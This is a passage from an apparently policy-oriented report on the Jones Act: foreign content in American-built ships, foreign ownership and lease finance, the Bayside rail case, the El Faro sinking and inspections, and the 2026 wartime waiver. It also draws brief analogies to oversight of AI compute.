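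Foreign share = 166.8 tonnes ÷ 13,394 tonnes = 1.25 percent

The limit for a ship of that weight is about 201 tonnes, so the yard had about 34 tonnes to spare. For two tankers the yard planned for another customer in 2012, the share was about 1.04 percent on the first and lower on the second. Because the Coast Guard gives these rulings before construction, a yard knows in advance how much it can import, and it has no legal reason to import less.

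A few ships qualify without passing the build test. Congress can exempt a ship by name, and a foreign ship wrecked in American waters can join the coastal trade if its owner spends three times its salvage value on repairs in an American yard. An American-built ship permanently loses its right to domestic trade if its owner rebuilds it abroad or moves it to a foreign flag.

### Korean designs in a Philadelphia yard

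The exclusion of machinery was the subject of a long fight over ten tankers. In the mid-2000s, the Norwegian industrial group Aker owned the Philadelphia yard that was building them. Marine Link's *Union Fights Aker Over Foreign Parts* (2006) reported that the yard had bought the design from South Korea's Hyundai Mipo Dockyard and was procuring components through Hyundai. Engine-room equipment arrived in large preassembled modules.

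The Metal Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, complained to the Coast Guard in May 2006. The Coast Guard approved the tankers that month and confirmed its decision in November, so the unions sued. Another yard, NASSCO in San Diego, planned to work the same way, and Marine Link reported that the two yards together planned about 22 tankers. Ron Ault, the department's president, predicted that the remaining yards would be "forced to follow or die". The department estimated that 55,000 jobs were at stake among the shipbuilders it represented and 250,000 more among makers of valves, pipe, specialty steel and propulsion equipment, according to The Maritime Executive's *Metal Trades Department (AFL-CIO) Sues US Coast Guard over Shipbuilding Practices* (2007).

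The unions argued that modules of this size disqualified the ships as American-built, and that a ship with an engine room from abroad had not been entirely assembled in the United States. Judge Gene Pratter rejected both arguments in August 2008, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court rules Aker ships are ‘made in USA’* (2008) reported. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's (2009) later summary of the case, the modules were not part of the hull or superstructure because they added nothing to the ship's strength or watertightness. The assembly condition applied to the ship as a whole, not to each thing inside it.

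The unions' view was probably closer to what most people mean by "built in the United States", but their reading of the regulation was harder to defend. If the assembly condition covered components, it would be difficult to say which ones it excluded, since somebody has to assemble every pump and switchboard too.

Yards and their suppliers relied on the ruling. In 2009 a company with Dutch affiliates got approval for dredges whose engine, pumps and controls would arrive from overseas in one 40-foot module, which an American yard would bolt to the deck. In 2014 NASSCO won approval for eight more tankers. Blenkey (2014) reported in *NASSCO can use “Asian angles” in Jones Act tankers* that much of the equipment and material would come through a Korean source, but most of the steel plate, flat bar, welding rod and paint would not.

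The Maritime Administration, another federal agency, uses a stricter definition when it guarantees shipbuilding loans. It excludes the cost of foreign components from the guarantee unless it grants a waiver. When Matson applied for a guarantee on two of its new ships, it needed waivers for the main engines, propeller shafting, steering gear, generators and switchboards, as well as for windows, ladders and laundry equipment. According to the Maritime Administration's *Notice of Made in America Law Waiver Request* (2024), domestic components are often unavailable or don't fit into a system whose other parts are foreign. Matson had to certify that American suppliers could not provide the items on time, at a competitive price or to a sufficient standard.

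The build test kept hull construction in the country but not a supply of competitive marine engines, which the Coast Guard does not count when it decides whether a ship is American-built. Anyone drafting a build test for data centres would have to decide whether accelerators count, as hulls do, or are exempt, as engines are.

### Hanwha's purchase of the yard

The build test does not consider the shipbuilder's nationality, so Aker could run the Philadelphia yard from Norway, and two Hanwha companies could buy it for $100 million in December 2024. Hanwha builds most of its ships on Geoje Island in South Korea, at one of the yards that the Jones Act exists to keep from competing on price for American coastal ships.

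Hanwha plans a $5 billion programme in Philadelphia that would add two docks and three quays (Marine News, 2026). By April 2026 it had spent over $100 million on improvements, and the workforce had grown from around 1,700 to about 2,100 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May the newspaper judged that the yard was still far from fulfilling the promises of billions that the American and South Korean presidents had made the year before.

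Matson's new ships follow the established pattern. In July 2026 longshoremen spent days unloading fuel tanks and other equipment for the second ship from a Korean-owned freighter from the Chinese port of Nansha. The ships can run on two fuels, and the tanks presumably fall under the Coast Guard's exclusion for tanks separate from the hull. In 2021 the Coast Guard also excluded the steel shelters that enclose liquefied gas tanks, whatever their size. Matson expects the first ship in early 2027 and the last in 2028.

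Protected orders have not made the yard profitable. It lost about $15 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $33 million in the first, and Hanwha told investors that container ships of Matson's kind lose money. Hanwha also says it lost money on a $1.7 billion contract for five government training ships. It expects a profit in 2027 from further government work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the yard will build two missile-tracking ships for the defence department. Matson's high price is therefore not a sign of high margins at the yard.

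In 2025 Hanwha ordered a gas carrier from its own Philadelphia yard for roughly $252 million. The yard holds the main contract and the ship will fly the American flag, but gCaptain reported that a "significant portion" of the construction would take place at Geoje, in South Korea, and that the ship would not comply with the Jones Act. The Matson ships come from the same yard and also rely on Asian suppliers, but a Korean workforce will do much of the steelwork on the gas carrier, so it can't carry cargo between American ports. Hanwha says it will use such projects to move its technology to Philadelphia gradually.

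### Who counts as an American owner

The ownership test requires citizens to own 75 percent of a company's stock. The company must also be incorporated in the United States, and its chief executive and board chairman must be citizens. Foreign directors may number no more than a minority of a quorum, so a nine-member board with a quorum of five can have at most two.

Under the regulations, a company also fails the ownership test if foreigners control it by means other than shares, such as an absolute right to direct its business, replace its chief executive or decide where its ships go. A right merely to take part in such decisions doesn't count as control, and neither does a right to interest or another financial return.

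The 75 percent threshold is looser than it looks, because it applies to one company at a time. Suppose that foreigners hold 25 percent of a shipowning company and an American holding company has the rest. The holding company counts as a citizen if it passes the 75 percent test in its own right, so foreigners can own a quarter of that too. The American share of the ship's profits is then:

0.75 × 0.75 = 56 percent

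Three layers of ownership, each 75 percent American, would reduce the American share to 42 percent. The rules for fishing vessels prevent this by requiring 75 percent "at each tier" and "in the aggregate". The rules for coastal cargo ships don't contain those words, although the ban on foreign control still applies at every level.

### The lease-finance exception

Since 1996 a foreign company has also been able to own the whole ship, under a leasing exception that Congress created that year and amended in 2004. Operators often prefer to lease a ship from a finance company instead of buying it, but under the older law the finance company had to pass the 75 percent test itself. In the Coast Guard's view, this "severely restricted the sources of available capital" (Federal Register, 2004).

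Under the Coast Guard's rules, the ship must still be American-built and its owner must be organised under American law, though the owner's parent company can be foreign. The corporate group's main business must be leasing or finance, not running ships. The owner must also hand the ship to an American citizen under a demise charter, also called a bareboat charter, in which the customer takes possession of the ship, crews it and runs it as an owner would. According to Marine Link, the reasoning is that the ship stays in the physical custody and control of Americans, which is what matters for national security.

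The ten tankers from the union lawsuit ended up under this exception. Their owner was American Shipping Company, which Aker had listed on the Oslo stock exchange in 2005 and which later separated from the yard. It was based in Lysaker, outside Oslo, and its chief executive and chair were both Norwegian. Its American subsidiaries owned ten leasing companies with one tanker each. Overseas Shipholding Group, an operator in Tampa, Florida, chartered all ten tankers and supplied the crews.

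American Shipping Company's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) states that the exception "permits foreign ownership of the ships under certain conditions". The company was Norwegian and had three full-time employees, but it owned 28 percent of the Jones Act tankers less than 20 years old and described its business as "a pure play Jones Act owner". In 2020 it earned $88.2 million in charter fees under contracts that obliged the operator to pay "come hell or high water", and it distributed $21.8 million to its shareholders. Its profit before tax was only about $1.7 million, because interest, other financing costs and depreciation took most of the income.

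In August 2023 the company agreed to sell the business to Maritime Partners, an investment firm in New Orleans. Marine Link's *Maritime Partners Buys AMSC's Jones Act Tanker Fleet* (2023) valued the deal at $746.7 million including debt, of which the Norwegian seller would receive $249.3 million in cash. When the sale closed in October, the charters passed to the buyer with the ships, so the operators kept their charters but paid rent to Maritime Partners instead of the seller in Lysaker.

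The exception does little harm if a government wants ships and crews for a war, since an American operator holds the ship either way, but it seriously weakens the rule if the aim is to keep the profits at home. Congress didn't have to choose between these aims while the ownership test covered both, and the exception suggests that it cared more about who holds the ships than who profits from them. Hanwha may need the same exception. Its American shipping subsidiary announced plans in late 2025 to build ten Jones Act tankers, but a subsidiary of a Korean company can't pass the 75 percent test. The subsidiary could lease the tankers to an American operator or sell them.

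### A railway about 100 feet long

A third group of companies relied on a Jones Act exception that lets foreign ships carry goods between American points if the journey includes a "through route" over a Canadian railway. Alaska Reefer Management, a subsidiary of the fishing company American Seafoods, used the exception to move frozen pollock from Alaska to the East Coast.

Foreign ships took the fish from Dutch Harbor, Alaska, through the Panama Canal to Bayside, a port in New Brunswick a short drive from Maine. Moving the fish by foreign ship and truck alone would have broken the law, so workers at Bayside loaded it into trucks, and each truck drove up a ramp onto one of two rail cars. The Maritime Executive describes a 100-foot track with no destination. The train went a short way along it and came back, and the truck then drove off and took the fish to Maine by road.

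According to Law Commentary, the Justice Department accepted that the companies had earlier shipped their goods legally over the New Brunswick Southern Railway, a route of more than 30 miles. The short track cut the rail journey to less than a thousandth of its former length, and the department argued that the companies built it to save money.

CBP, the customs agency, began investigating in 2017 and in August 2021 sent penalty notices to the two companies that arranged the shipments, Alaska Reefer Management and Kloosterboer International Forwarding, and to shipowners, the terminal operator and customers. The Quoddy Tides, a local newspaper in Maine, reported that the penalties totaled over $350 million, 35 times the previous highest penalty under the Act. Kloosterboer's forwarding company faced $25 million in penalties, almost 15 times its annual net income.

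The two companies sued in September 2021, arguing that the exception applied because the fish had travelled by Canadian rail. In its reply, the government called the arrangement "a calculated and secret scheme" to escape the Jones Act, as Saving Seafood (2021) reported. The parties settled in July 2023, and the federal court in Alaska approved the settlement in February 2024. The companies paid $9.5 million and the government withdrew all the penalties. International Trade Today's *Alaska Court Approves Settlement of Jones Act Penalty Suit* (2024) reports that CBP had sought over $400 million, so the companies paid less than 2.5 percent of that amount.

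The case ended in a settlement, so no final judgment decided how much railway the exception requires. The U.S. Department of Justice says the shipments had gone on for over a decade, which makes the $9.5 million settlement less than $1 million a year. The companies may well have saved more than that by not using American ships, though neither side published the savings. The larger deterrent was probably the threat of the original penalties, which would have ruined some of the firms.

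The shipyards got better treatment than the fish shippers because they declared their foreign parts and got the Coast Guard's approval before they built, but the two groups had much the same motive. A yard imports close to the weight that the limit allows, a foreign investor takes whatever form of ownership the charter rules permit, and the fish shippers built a railway only about long enough for a truck. In each case, the wording of the rule determined how much American (or Canadian) content the law produced, and the Act's stated purpose had little influence.

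If the wording were stricter, firms would pass on the cost or give up the trade. If the Coast Guard began to count engines when deciding whether a ship is American-built, Matson would have to pay more for an American engine, wait until someone could make one, or keep its old ships running.

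## The sinking of El Faro: whether a domestic fleet is a safer fleet

An old ship kept running because a new one costs too much may be less safe, but the Jones Act's defenders argue that vetted American crews under American law make coastal shipping more secure. The loss of the cargo ship El Faro bears on both claims. It sank in a hurricane near the Bahamas on 1 October 2015, and all 33 people aboard died.

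El Faro passed the build, ownership and operation tests. Sun Shipbuilding of Chester, Pennsylvania, built it in 1975 for the Puerto Rico trade. TOTE Maritime Puerto Rico owned it, and a sister company, TOTE Services, ran it under the US flag. Its steering gear came from Kawasaki in Japan, which the build test allows. Five of the dead were Polish contractors who were refitting the cargo decks for the ship's planned move to the Alaska route.

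The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, and the Coast Guard both investigated the sinking. They shared evidence but reached their conclusions separately. The NTSB published *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017). The Coast Guard convened a Marine Board of Investigation, which heard 76 witnesses and published *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017).

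### The last voyage

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan on the evening of 29 September, as the storm Joaquin strengthened east of the Bahamas. The NTSB considered the departure reasonable because the ship was fast and had other routes available. The master steered a little south of the usual course, but Joaquin moved southwest, contrary to the forecasts. Mates on successive watches suggested a safer course, but he kept to his own. According to Simpson, in *El Faro Captain Ignored Storm Reports Before Sinking*, one of his weather sources was a program whose data ran six hours late, and the officers did not know about the delay. The ship was also receiving more current reports, but the NTSB found that he did not use them.

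By about four in the morning on 1 October, the wind on the port side had tilted the ship to starboard. Water entered one hold through an open hatch, and cars there broke loose. The NTSB thinks that at least one car probably struck a seawater pipe, and that water then entered faster than the pumps could remove it. The Marine Board could not determine whether the pipe broke.

Just before six, the master turned the ship so that the wind would make it lean to port instead of starboard and the crew could deal with the hatch. The turn probably stopped the engine. The engine's lubrication pumps drew oil through a pipe 22 inches to starboard of the oil tank's centre line. When the ship leaned to port, the oil ran away from the pipe, the pumps took in air, and a safety device cut off the steam. The crew usually kept about 1,345 gallons of oil in the tank, while the company's manual called for 1,426.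 The NTSB concluded that more oil would have improved the odds of keeping the engine running, and that the crew most likely did not know how far the ship could lean before the engine failed.

Without power, El Faro drifted side-on to the hurricane, and seawater most likely poured into more holds through ventilation openings the crew had not closed. The master gave the order to abandon ship at 7:29, and the bridge recording ends ten minutes later.

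### Failures by the master, the company and the inspectors

The NTSB named three failures by the master as the probable cause: he did too little to avoid the hurricane, did not use the latest weather information and mustered the crew too late. It listed TOTE's oversight and safety management among the contributing factors. The company had not made sure that the ship had a working wind gauge, did not track its position relative to the storm, and had not properly trained the officers to use the software that calculated the ship's stability.

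In his December 2017 verdict, the Commandant of the U.S. Coast Guard also put the master's decision first, but he was harsher about the company. According to TOTE's former safety manager, the company had deliberately stopped helping masters plan around storms, although it ran a regular service through a hurricane zone. The Commandant called this decision "irresponsible and inexcusable".

He also criticised his own service and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). ABS is a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them. It covers 92 percent of the large US-flag fleet. Since 1995 the Coast Guard's Alternate Compliance Program has let a ship obtain its federal safety certificate by passing a classification society's examination, followed by a lighter Coast Guard check.

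ABS surveyors visited El Faro seven times in 2015. In January one of them found cracked welds in a ballast tank and let the repair wait until 2016. In March a Coast Guard inspector called the ship "fit for route and service". The colleague who examined its machinery had not yet qualified on steam engines, which had become so rare that few inspectors knew them. The Coast Guard had closed its centre of expertise on old vessels in 2013.

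After the sinking, senior Coast Guard inspectors examined 15 ships in the programme that the service had marked as higher risks and found safety deficiencies on all of them. Owners scrapped three, and the Coast Guard forbade two others to sail. The inspectors found severe corrosion in the ventilation shafts of El Faro's sister ship, El Yunque, and TOTE withdrew it for scrap in August 2016. The Marine Board called for "seminal change" in how the programme was run, according to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*. Marine Link describes the programme as a contributing factor in the loss rather than a direct cause, which fits the NTSB's finding that neither the condition of the machinery nor the strength of the hull played a part.

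The Coast Guard had received much of this criticism before. The bulk carrier Marine Electric sank off Virginia in 1983, killing 31 of the 34 people aboard, according to the NTSB's *Sinking of the Freight Vessel El Faro*. The board that investigated found that ABS had surveyed the ship badly and that Coast Guard inspectors were too inexperienced to notice. It recommended that government employees do this work instead, but the Commandant refused, and delegation grew. The Commandant in 2017 also kept delegation, saying the Coast Guard could no longer do without it, and promised closer supervision. The Coast Guard now publishes a yearly report on deficiencies in American ships, such as the *2024 Flag State Control Annual Report* (2025).

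All of these organisations were American, and the Coast Guard had full legal authority over the ship, its owner and its crew. But it didn't have enough skilled people to check ABS's work. Heim and colleagues' plan to have compute providers verify customers on the government's behalf would run the same risk, since a government that stops doing inspections gradually loses the ability to judge them.

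### Old ships under old rules

International merchant ships last roughly 20 to 30 years on average, and El Faro was 40. Of the 311 American ocean-going vessels the NTSB counted in service, 152 dated from before 1986, so about half the fleet was past the age at which a typical ship elsewhere is scrapped. The high price of American-built ships is an obvious explanation, and TOTE's plans fit it. The company had two new gas-fuelled ships coming for the Puerto Rico run, but it planned to move El Faro to Alaska instead of retiring it.

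However, the comparison overstates the effect of the build test. The NTSB's total is well above the number of privately owned, ocean-going US-flagged ships, so it presumably includes the government's old reserve ships, which the government can replace with foreign-built ones.

The coastal fleet's age also varied by ship type. The ten tankers that Aker's Philadelphia yard built were at most about ten years old when El Faro sank. El Faro was a specialised ship for trailers and cars, a kind that a small protected market rarely reorders. It had also been out of service for about two years before December 2013 and for much of the three years before that, so it had less wear than its age suggests.

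Defenders can add that a well-maintained ship may be safe at 40, but the evidence on El Faro's maintenance is mixed. Its boilers produced steam and electricity until just before it sank. However, its two oil pumps were due for repair that November, and the condition of its sister ship, El Yunque, suggests that TOTE and its inspectors had left serious corrosion uncorrected.

El Faro's age did affect which rules applied to it, because regulators usually apply new safety standards only to new ships. In the early 1980s they recognised that open lifeboats protected people poorly, and from 1986 new ocean-going ships had to carry enclosed ones. El Faro still legally carried open boats when it sank 29 years later. In 1989 the Coast Guard proposed requiring enclosed lifeboats on all ocean-going ships by July 2001, but it dropped the idea because of the cost, worries about competitiveness and a lack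 of support from other countries. International rules also began to require damage control information for cargo ships in 1992, but El Faro was too old to be covered.

Rebuilding the ship did not make it subject to the new standards either. In 1993 a yard lengthened El Faro by 90 feet, and the Coast Guard let it keep its existing lifeboats. In 2005 and 2006 the owner converted it to carry containers on deck, which let it sit more than two feet deeper in the water and brought the openings in its hull that much closer to the waterline. The Coast Guard ruled that this was not a major conversion, but the NTSB later disagreed. Simpson reports a preliminary finding that El Faro would not have met the stability standards for a ship built at the time of the inquiry.

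The NTSB thought modern lifeboats might have saved some of the crew, though the chance seems slim. The ship was leaning too far to launch its boats, and a representative of their manufacturer knew of no successful launch with survivors in winds above 96 knots. The Commandant wrote that the accident "did not occur due to a lack of standards or requirements". This is convincing about the master and the company, but less so about the equipment, because better standards existed but did not apply to a ship that old.

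To the extent that the build test delays the replacement of old ships, it leaves more ships under outdated safety rules, even though it does not relax any rule itself. A build test for accelerators could have a similar effect if it kept a country on older chips that do not support confidential computing.

The sinking of El Faro shows that an American-built, American-owned ship can sail for years with bad safety management and weak inspections. It doesn't show whether a domestic fleet is safer than a foreign one, which would require comparing loss rates for ships of similar type and age. Such disasters are rare in the American fleet, and the last comparable one before El Faro was the Marine Electric, 32 years earlier.

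### Inspecting foreign ships in port

The United States relies first on international conventions to keep the foreign ships in its international trade safe. Governments negotiate these conventions through the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers how ships are built and equipped, and others cover pollution and crew training. The country whose flag a ship flies must enforce the conventions, usually with help from classification societies.

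Some flag countries enforce shipping conventions badly. Port State control therefore lets the country where a ship calls send its own inspectors aboard, check the ship against the conventions and detain it until the owner corrects serious faults. This power comes from territorial jurisdiction, so it covers any ship in Houston, regardless of who built or owns it.

The Coast Guard's figures come from U.S. Coast Guard (2024), *2024 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2025) and *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026).

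| Year | Safety examinations of foreign ships | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8,278 | 101 | 1.22% |
| 2024 | 8,710 | 82 | 0.94% |
| 2025 | 8,999 | 77 | 0.85% |

In 2024, 11,273 ships under 79 flags made 84,034 calls at American ports, according to IIMS's *USCG PSC Annual Report 2024*. The Coast Guard carried out about one examination for every ten calls. To get more from these examinations, it grades flags on their records. A flag can earn a quality status called QUALSHIP 21 if its three-year detention rate stays below 1 percent and it meets other conditions. The Bahamas, with a rate of about 0.56 percent, expects to regain the status, according to Container News' *BMA records near-record Port State Control performance in 2025*. The Marshall Islands, one of the world's three largest registries, has held it for 22 years in a row, according to Marine Link's *Republic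 of the Marshall Islands Recognized for 22 Consecutive Years of QUALSHIP* (2026). The Coast Guard also names the ships it detains and their flags in its *Monthly List of IMO Reportable Detentions*, which gives owners and registries a reason to care about their reputation.

A low detention rate could mean good ships or lenient inspectors, and rates from different regions are hard to compare because each region chooses which ships to inspect. The Tokyo MOU, an agreement among port authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025 and detained 1,255 ships, or 3.53 percent. According to *Tokyo MOU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the region's casualty and detention rates have fallen in close correlation. That is encouraging, but it is the Tokyo MOU's own assessment, and newer ships or better navigation equipment could account for part of the fall in casualties.

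Port State control also subjects a foreign ship to inspection by governments other than its own. A Liberian-flag ship that trades between Rotterdam and Houston answers to Liberia, the Dutch inspectors and the Coast Guard. El Faro, which ran between Jacksonville and San Juan, was inspected only by the Coast Guard and the classification society to which the Coast Guard had delegated the work. A ship that stays in a protected domestic trade is not inspected by any foreign government.

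American law treats a ship's origin and its safety separately. A Korean-built tanker with a Greek owner may unload in Houston if it meets the safety conventions, but it may not carry fuel from there to New York, however safe it is. El Faro could carry cargo to Puerto Rico because it was American-built, American-owned and American-crewed, but this neither exempted it from safety rules nor helped it meet them. The United States can therefore hold thousands of foreign ships to a safety standard each year without owning, building or crewing any of them.

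Port inspections reach only ships that come into port. The Paris MoU (2026), the agreement among European port authorities and Canada, warns that some ships operating outside legitimate oversight pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at any port, and so escape inspection. It also reports a higher detention rate for 2025 and has found no single cause for the rise. Inspectors also cannot foresee what a captain will do when a storm changes course.

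Port State control depends on ships coming into port. Data centres don't move, so a government that wanted to copy it would need another point of access. It would already have authority over a cluster on its own soil. For a cluster abroad, it could set conditions on the chips the operator buys or on the sale of the finished model, as the EU AI Act does for models sold in Europe. Neither condition would reach a foreign developer that needed neither its chips nor its customers, just as Paris MoU inspections don't reach ships that pass its members' coasts without stopping.

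## The 2026 suspension of the Jones Act during the Iran war

Congress passed the Jones Act partly so that the United States would have enough ships of its own in a war. In March 2026, less than three weeks into a war with Iran, the government suspended the Act for fuel and several hundred other products, so that foreign ships could carry them between American ports. The waiver now runs to 14 February 2027 and is already the longest in the Act's history.

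### The power to waive the Act

The power to waive the Jones Act comes from Section 501 of Title 46 of the U.S. Code, *Waiver of navigation and vessel-inspection laws*, which has two branches with very different limits.

| | Section 501(a) | Section 501(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Secretary of Defense | The President |
| Ground | National defence, "to address an immediate adverse effect on military operations" | National defence |
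| Check on American ships | The Secretary confirms to Congress, within 24 hours of the request, that there are too few | The Maritime Administrator must first find that none are available, and publish the finding |
| Scope | Whatever the Secretary considers necessary | One ship at a time |
| Time limit | None | 10 days, renewable up to 45 days for one set of events |

Neither branch mentions fuel prices. Under Section 501(a), the Department of Homeland Security grants the waiver but has no discretion, because it "shall waive" the law once the Secretary asks.

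Earlier waivers were short or covered few voyages. *American Seapower*, a paper by Grant for the pro-Jones Act Lexington Institute, puts the waiver after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 at 18 days and the one after Superstorm Sandy in 2012 at about three weeks. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists only four voyages under waivers in 2021 and 2022, including two that carried fuel to the New York area in May 2021.

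### From a blanket waiver to approval of each voyage

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's retaliation effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and fuel prices rose sharply. The Defense Department requested a waiver under Section 501(a), and Homeland Security granted it on 17 March for 60 days. *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026* (Lewis, 2026) counts 659 product categories covered by the waiver, including crude oil, refined fuel, natural gas, coal and fertiliser. Any foreign ship could carry these products between American ports, even if an American ship was available. The operator only had to notify Customs and Border Protection beforehand and report to the Maritime Administration within ten days of the voyage's end.

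In April Homeland Security extended the waiver by 90 days, from 18 May to 16 August. Supporters of the Act argued that the emergency ended during that period, citing a British shipping information centre's declaration on 18 June that the strait was open. The American Action Forum's *The Jones Act Petroleum Waiver* (2026), which favours extending the waiver or repealing the Act, still described the strait as effectively closed on 2 September.

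On 10 August the administration extended the waiver again, to 15 November, but cut the list of covered products from more than 600 to about 230 and began requiring approval for each voyage. These changes followed pressure from shipbuilders and their allies in Congress, according to *White House extends Jones Act waiver through mid-November* (Bikales and Hawkins, 2026).

Under CBP's *Updated Guidance #4* (2026), a company that wants to use a foreign ship emails a "Vessel Availability Request" to the Department of War and the Maritime Administration, with a copy to CBP. The company lists the ship, its flag, its owner and operator and their country, the ports, the dates and the cargo, and explains why the voyage serves national defence. The Maritime Administration then surveys the owners of qualified American ships, who normally have 24 hours to say whether they can take the cargo in time. It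 passes the answers to the Department of War, which either authorises the foreign ship or finds that an American one can carry the cargo.

This procedure resembles the availability check in Section 501(b), but the waiver is still based on Section 501(a). The 45-day limit therefore doesn't apply, and the Department of War makes the final decision instead of the Maritime Administration. American shipowners objected to that in August, according to Argus Media's *US domestic shippers urge thorough Jones Act review* (2026). In November Homeland Security extended the waiver a third time and kept the procedure.

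The legal basis for the suspension looks weak. The White House press secretary said in March that the purpose was to "mitigate the short-term disruptions to the oil market", which is not a military operation. *Report Challenges National Security Case for Extended Jones Act Waiver* (Schuler, 2026) reported that Navigistics, a consulting firm working for the American Maritime Partnership (AMP), the main lobby for the Act, found no military-grade fuel on any of the first 78 completed voyages. The White House defended the August extension as a way to keep the armed forces and key industries supplied. A court would probably find little to overturn, because section 501(a) leaves the judgement of necessity to the Secretary. The Secretary must explain the request to Congress but not to the public. According to Argus Media, the law firm Reed Smith noted in late May that the official justification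 was still unpublished.

### What foreign ships carried

Companies were slow to use the waiver. The Maritime Administration's reports listed 30 uses by 4 May and 63 by 26 May. In the waiver's first weeks, *Trump's Shipping Waiver Does Not Boost Oil Flows Within US* (Khan and Mukherjee, 2026) found that many foreign tankers were stuck inside the Strait of Hormuz, which made the others expensive, and that refiners could earn more by selling fuel abroad. Uncertainty about tax on the voyages also put some companies off.

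Administration data cited in MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) showed about 300 waivers from the blanket phase and about 48 from the August phase by 12 November. The rate fell from roughly two a day to one every two days, although late reports may add to the August count.

The White House puts the total at about 90 million barrels of petroleum by mid-November, according to The Maritime Executive's *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver Into 2027* (2026). The American Action Forum, using Cato Institute data, reports that 19.3 million barrels went from the Gulf Coast to the East Coast, 15.5 million to the West Coast and 6.2 million to Puerto Rico in the first 160 days.

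The East Coast figure can be roughly compared with Kellogg and Sweeney's model, in which free access for foreign tankers raised shipments on that route by 118 million barrels a year. Under the waiver, the pace was about 44 million a year, and some of that may have replaced cargo on American ships. But the model covers 2018 and 2019, when foreign tankers were cheap, and it treats access as permanent, so owners could plan for it. A temporary waiver during a tanker shortage was bound to raise shipments by less.

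### The effect on fuel prices

The White House credits the waiver with helping to temper the rise in energy prices, according to Bikales and Hawkins. Opponents estimate that its effect on the price of petrol was close to zero, and the American Action Forum, which supports the waiver, also found the effect minimal. McCown (2026), in *The Jones Act Waivers Aren’t Achieving Stated Purpose*, written for the Navy League's Center for Maritime Strategy, took the nine relevant tanker loads reported by 28 April. They came to 104.5 million gallons, or 0.66 percent of American gasoline consumption in the period. McCown multiplied this by the freight saving on a 2021 waiver voyage, 2.38 cents a gallon:

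0.0066 × 2.38 cents = 0.016 cents per gallon nationwide

The nine loads were an early sample, and the saving came from a different market. The American Action Forum's later, more favorable estimate is that the waiver would save $99.9 million to $110.1 million between March and November. Americans use about 8.75 million barrels of gasoline a day, so even if drivers received the whole saving, it would be only about 0.12 cents a gallon.

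That estimate is probably too high for the East Coast, where it applies Kellogg and Sweeney's figures from 2018 and 2019. In the spring of 2026, foreign tankers were so expensive that a Jones Act tanker was cheaper on that route, according to MarineLink's *Trump Domestic Shipping Waiver Fails to Drastically Reduce Gas Prices* (2026). From the Gulf to the West Coast, a foreign tanker cost about 6.6 cents a gallon less than a Jones Act tanker, or 1 percent of the California price, but few Jones Act tankers had been making that trip. The saving compared with what California would otherwise have bought, such as imported fuel, is unknown.

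Gasoline averaged $2.98 a gallon before the war, $4.49 in late May and $3.91 on 12 November. AMP treats these prices as proof that the waiver failed, and McCown points out that California received the most cargo and had the largest price increase. Neither fact is strong evidence, because shippers send fuel where it is scarce and expensive. A better argument is that the war cut the world's oil supply, and rearranging ships along the American coast could not replace the lost oil.

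### Whether American ships were available

Critics of the Act hold that the protected fleet was too small when the country needed it. Grabow (2026), in *Jones Act Waiver*, counts fewer than 60 Jones Act tankers among about 7,500 worldwide. The Cato Institute's *Jones Act Waiver Tracker* describes the Jones Act tankers as fully employed, so foreign ships carried additional cargo instead of taking work from them. In the first 70 days of the waiver, foreign tankers moved more gasoline and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast than all ships carried on that route from 2020 to 2025.

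Propane is the strongest example for critics of the Jones Act. The Jones Act fleet has no tankers for liquefied petroleum gas, so Puerto Rico had bought its propane from countries such as Nigeria and Chile. In the waiver's first 160 days, Puerto Rico received 0.8 million barrels from the Gulf Coast, more than twice as much as in the previous 20 years.

Operators say American tankers were available for most of the other work. Navigistics estimated that they were available for about 87 percent of qualifying voyages. Using brokers' data, AMP counted at least one available American ship for 49 of the 59 trips completed by 22 May. Many shippers, however, told the Maritime Administration that they had used a foreign ship because they could not find an American one. Both accounts may be right, since a ship that a broker lists as open may be the wrong size or free a week too late.

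Sam Norton, the chief executive of Overseas Shipholding Group, which runs the ten Philadelphia-built tankers, said that two foreign ships had carried fuel from the Gulf to Florida at freight rates 50 to 70 percent above comparable Jones Act rates. Norton cited this as evidence that the waiver saved nothing. But the American tankers were probably busy, because a shipper would have no reason to pay so much more for a foreign tanker if an American one were available at the lower rate.

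The August procedure is a fairer test than either side's data, because owners must now say whether they have a ship. The sharp drop in waivers since then suggests that American ships could have done a good part of the earlier work, though the drop also has other causes, including the shorter product list and the paperwork. About 48 foreign voyages still went ahead.

The comparison concerns civilian fuel. Defenders' strongest readiness argument is that the Act supplies trained mariners for military sealift, and the waiver figures aren't evidence for or against that.

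### The COSCO voyage

On 21 May the Chinese-flagged tanker Jin Zhou Wan left New Orleans with a cargo of asphalt under a national security waiver of the Jones Act, and on 28 May it reached New Haven, Connecticut. Its owner is a subsidiary of COSCO, the Chinese state shipping company, which has appeared on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to gCaptain's *Chinese COSCO Tanker Delivers Asphalt to Connecticut Under Jones Act Waiver*. The ship went on to work other domestic routes, and in July American mariners met it at a refinery pier in Garyville, Louisiana, to protest. Navigistics found that Chinese interests controlled 18.5 percent of the ships in its sample.

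The government could have prevented this without giving up the extra tankers. The Act's three tests are separate, but the blanket waiver lifted all of them for any owner. A narrower waiver might have dropped the build test and still excluded ships under Chinese control. The August form includes a question about the owner's country, but the published procedure doesn't bar owners from any country.

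Lewis notes that other American laws on ship inspection, labour and customs continued to apply to foreign ships under the waiver. The Coast Guard could still board the Jin Zhou Wan. This is an argument against basing oversight of AI compute on nationality. If a government relied on domestic ownership to control what happens in a training cluster, an emergency waiver issued to relieve a shortage would also remove that control. A duty on every cluster in the country to report and admit inspectors would remain in force.

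### What a waiver does to investment

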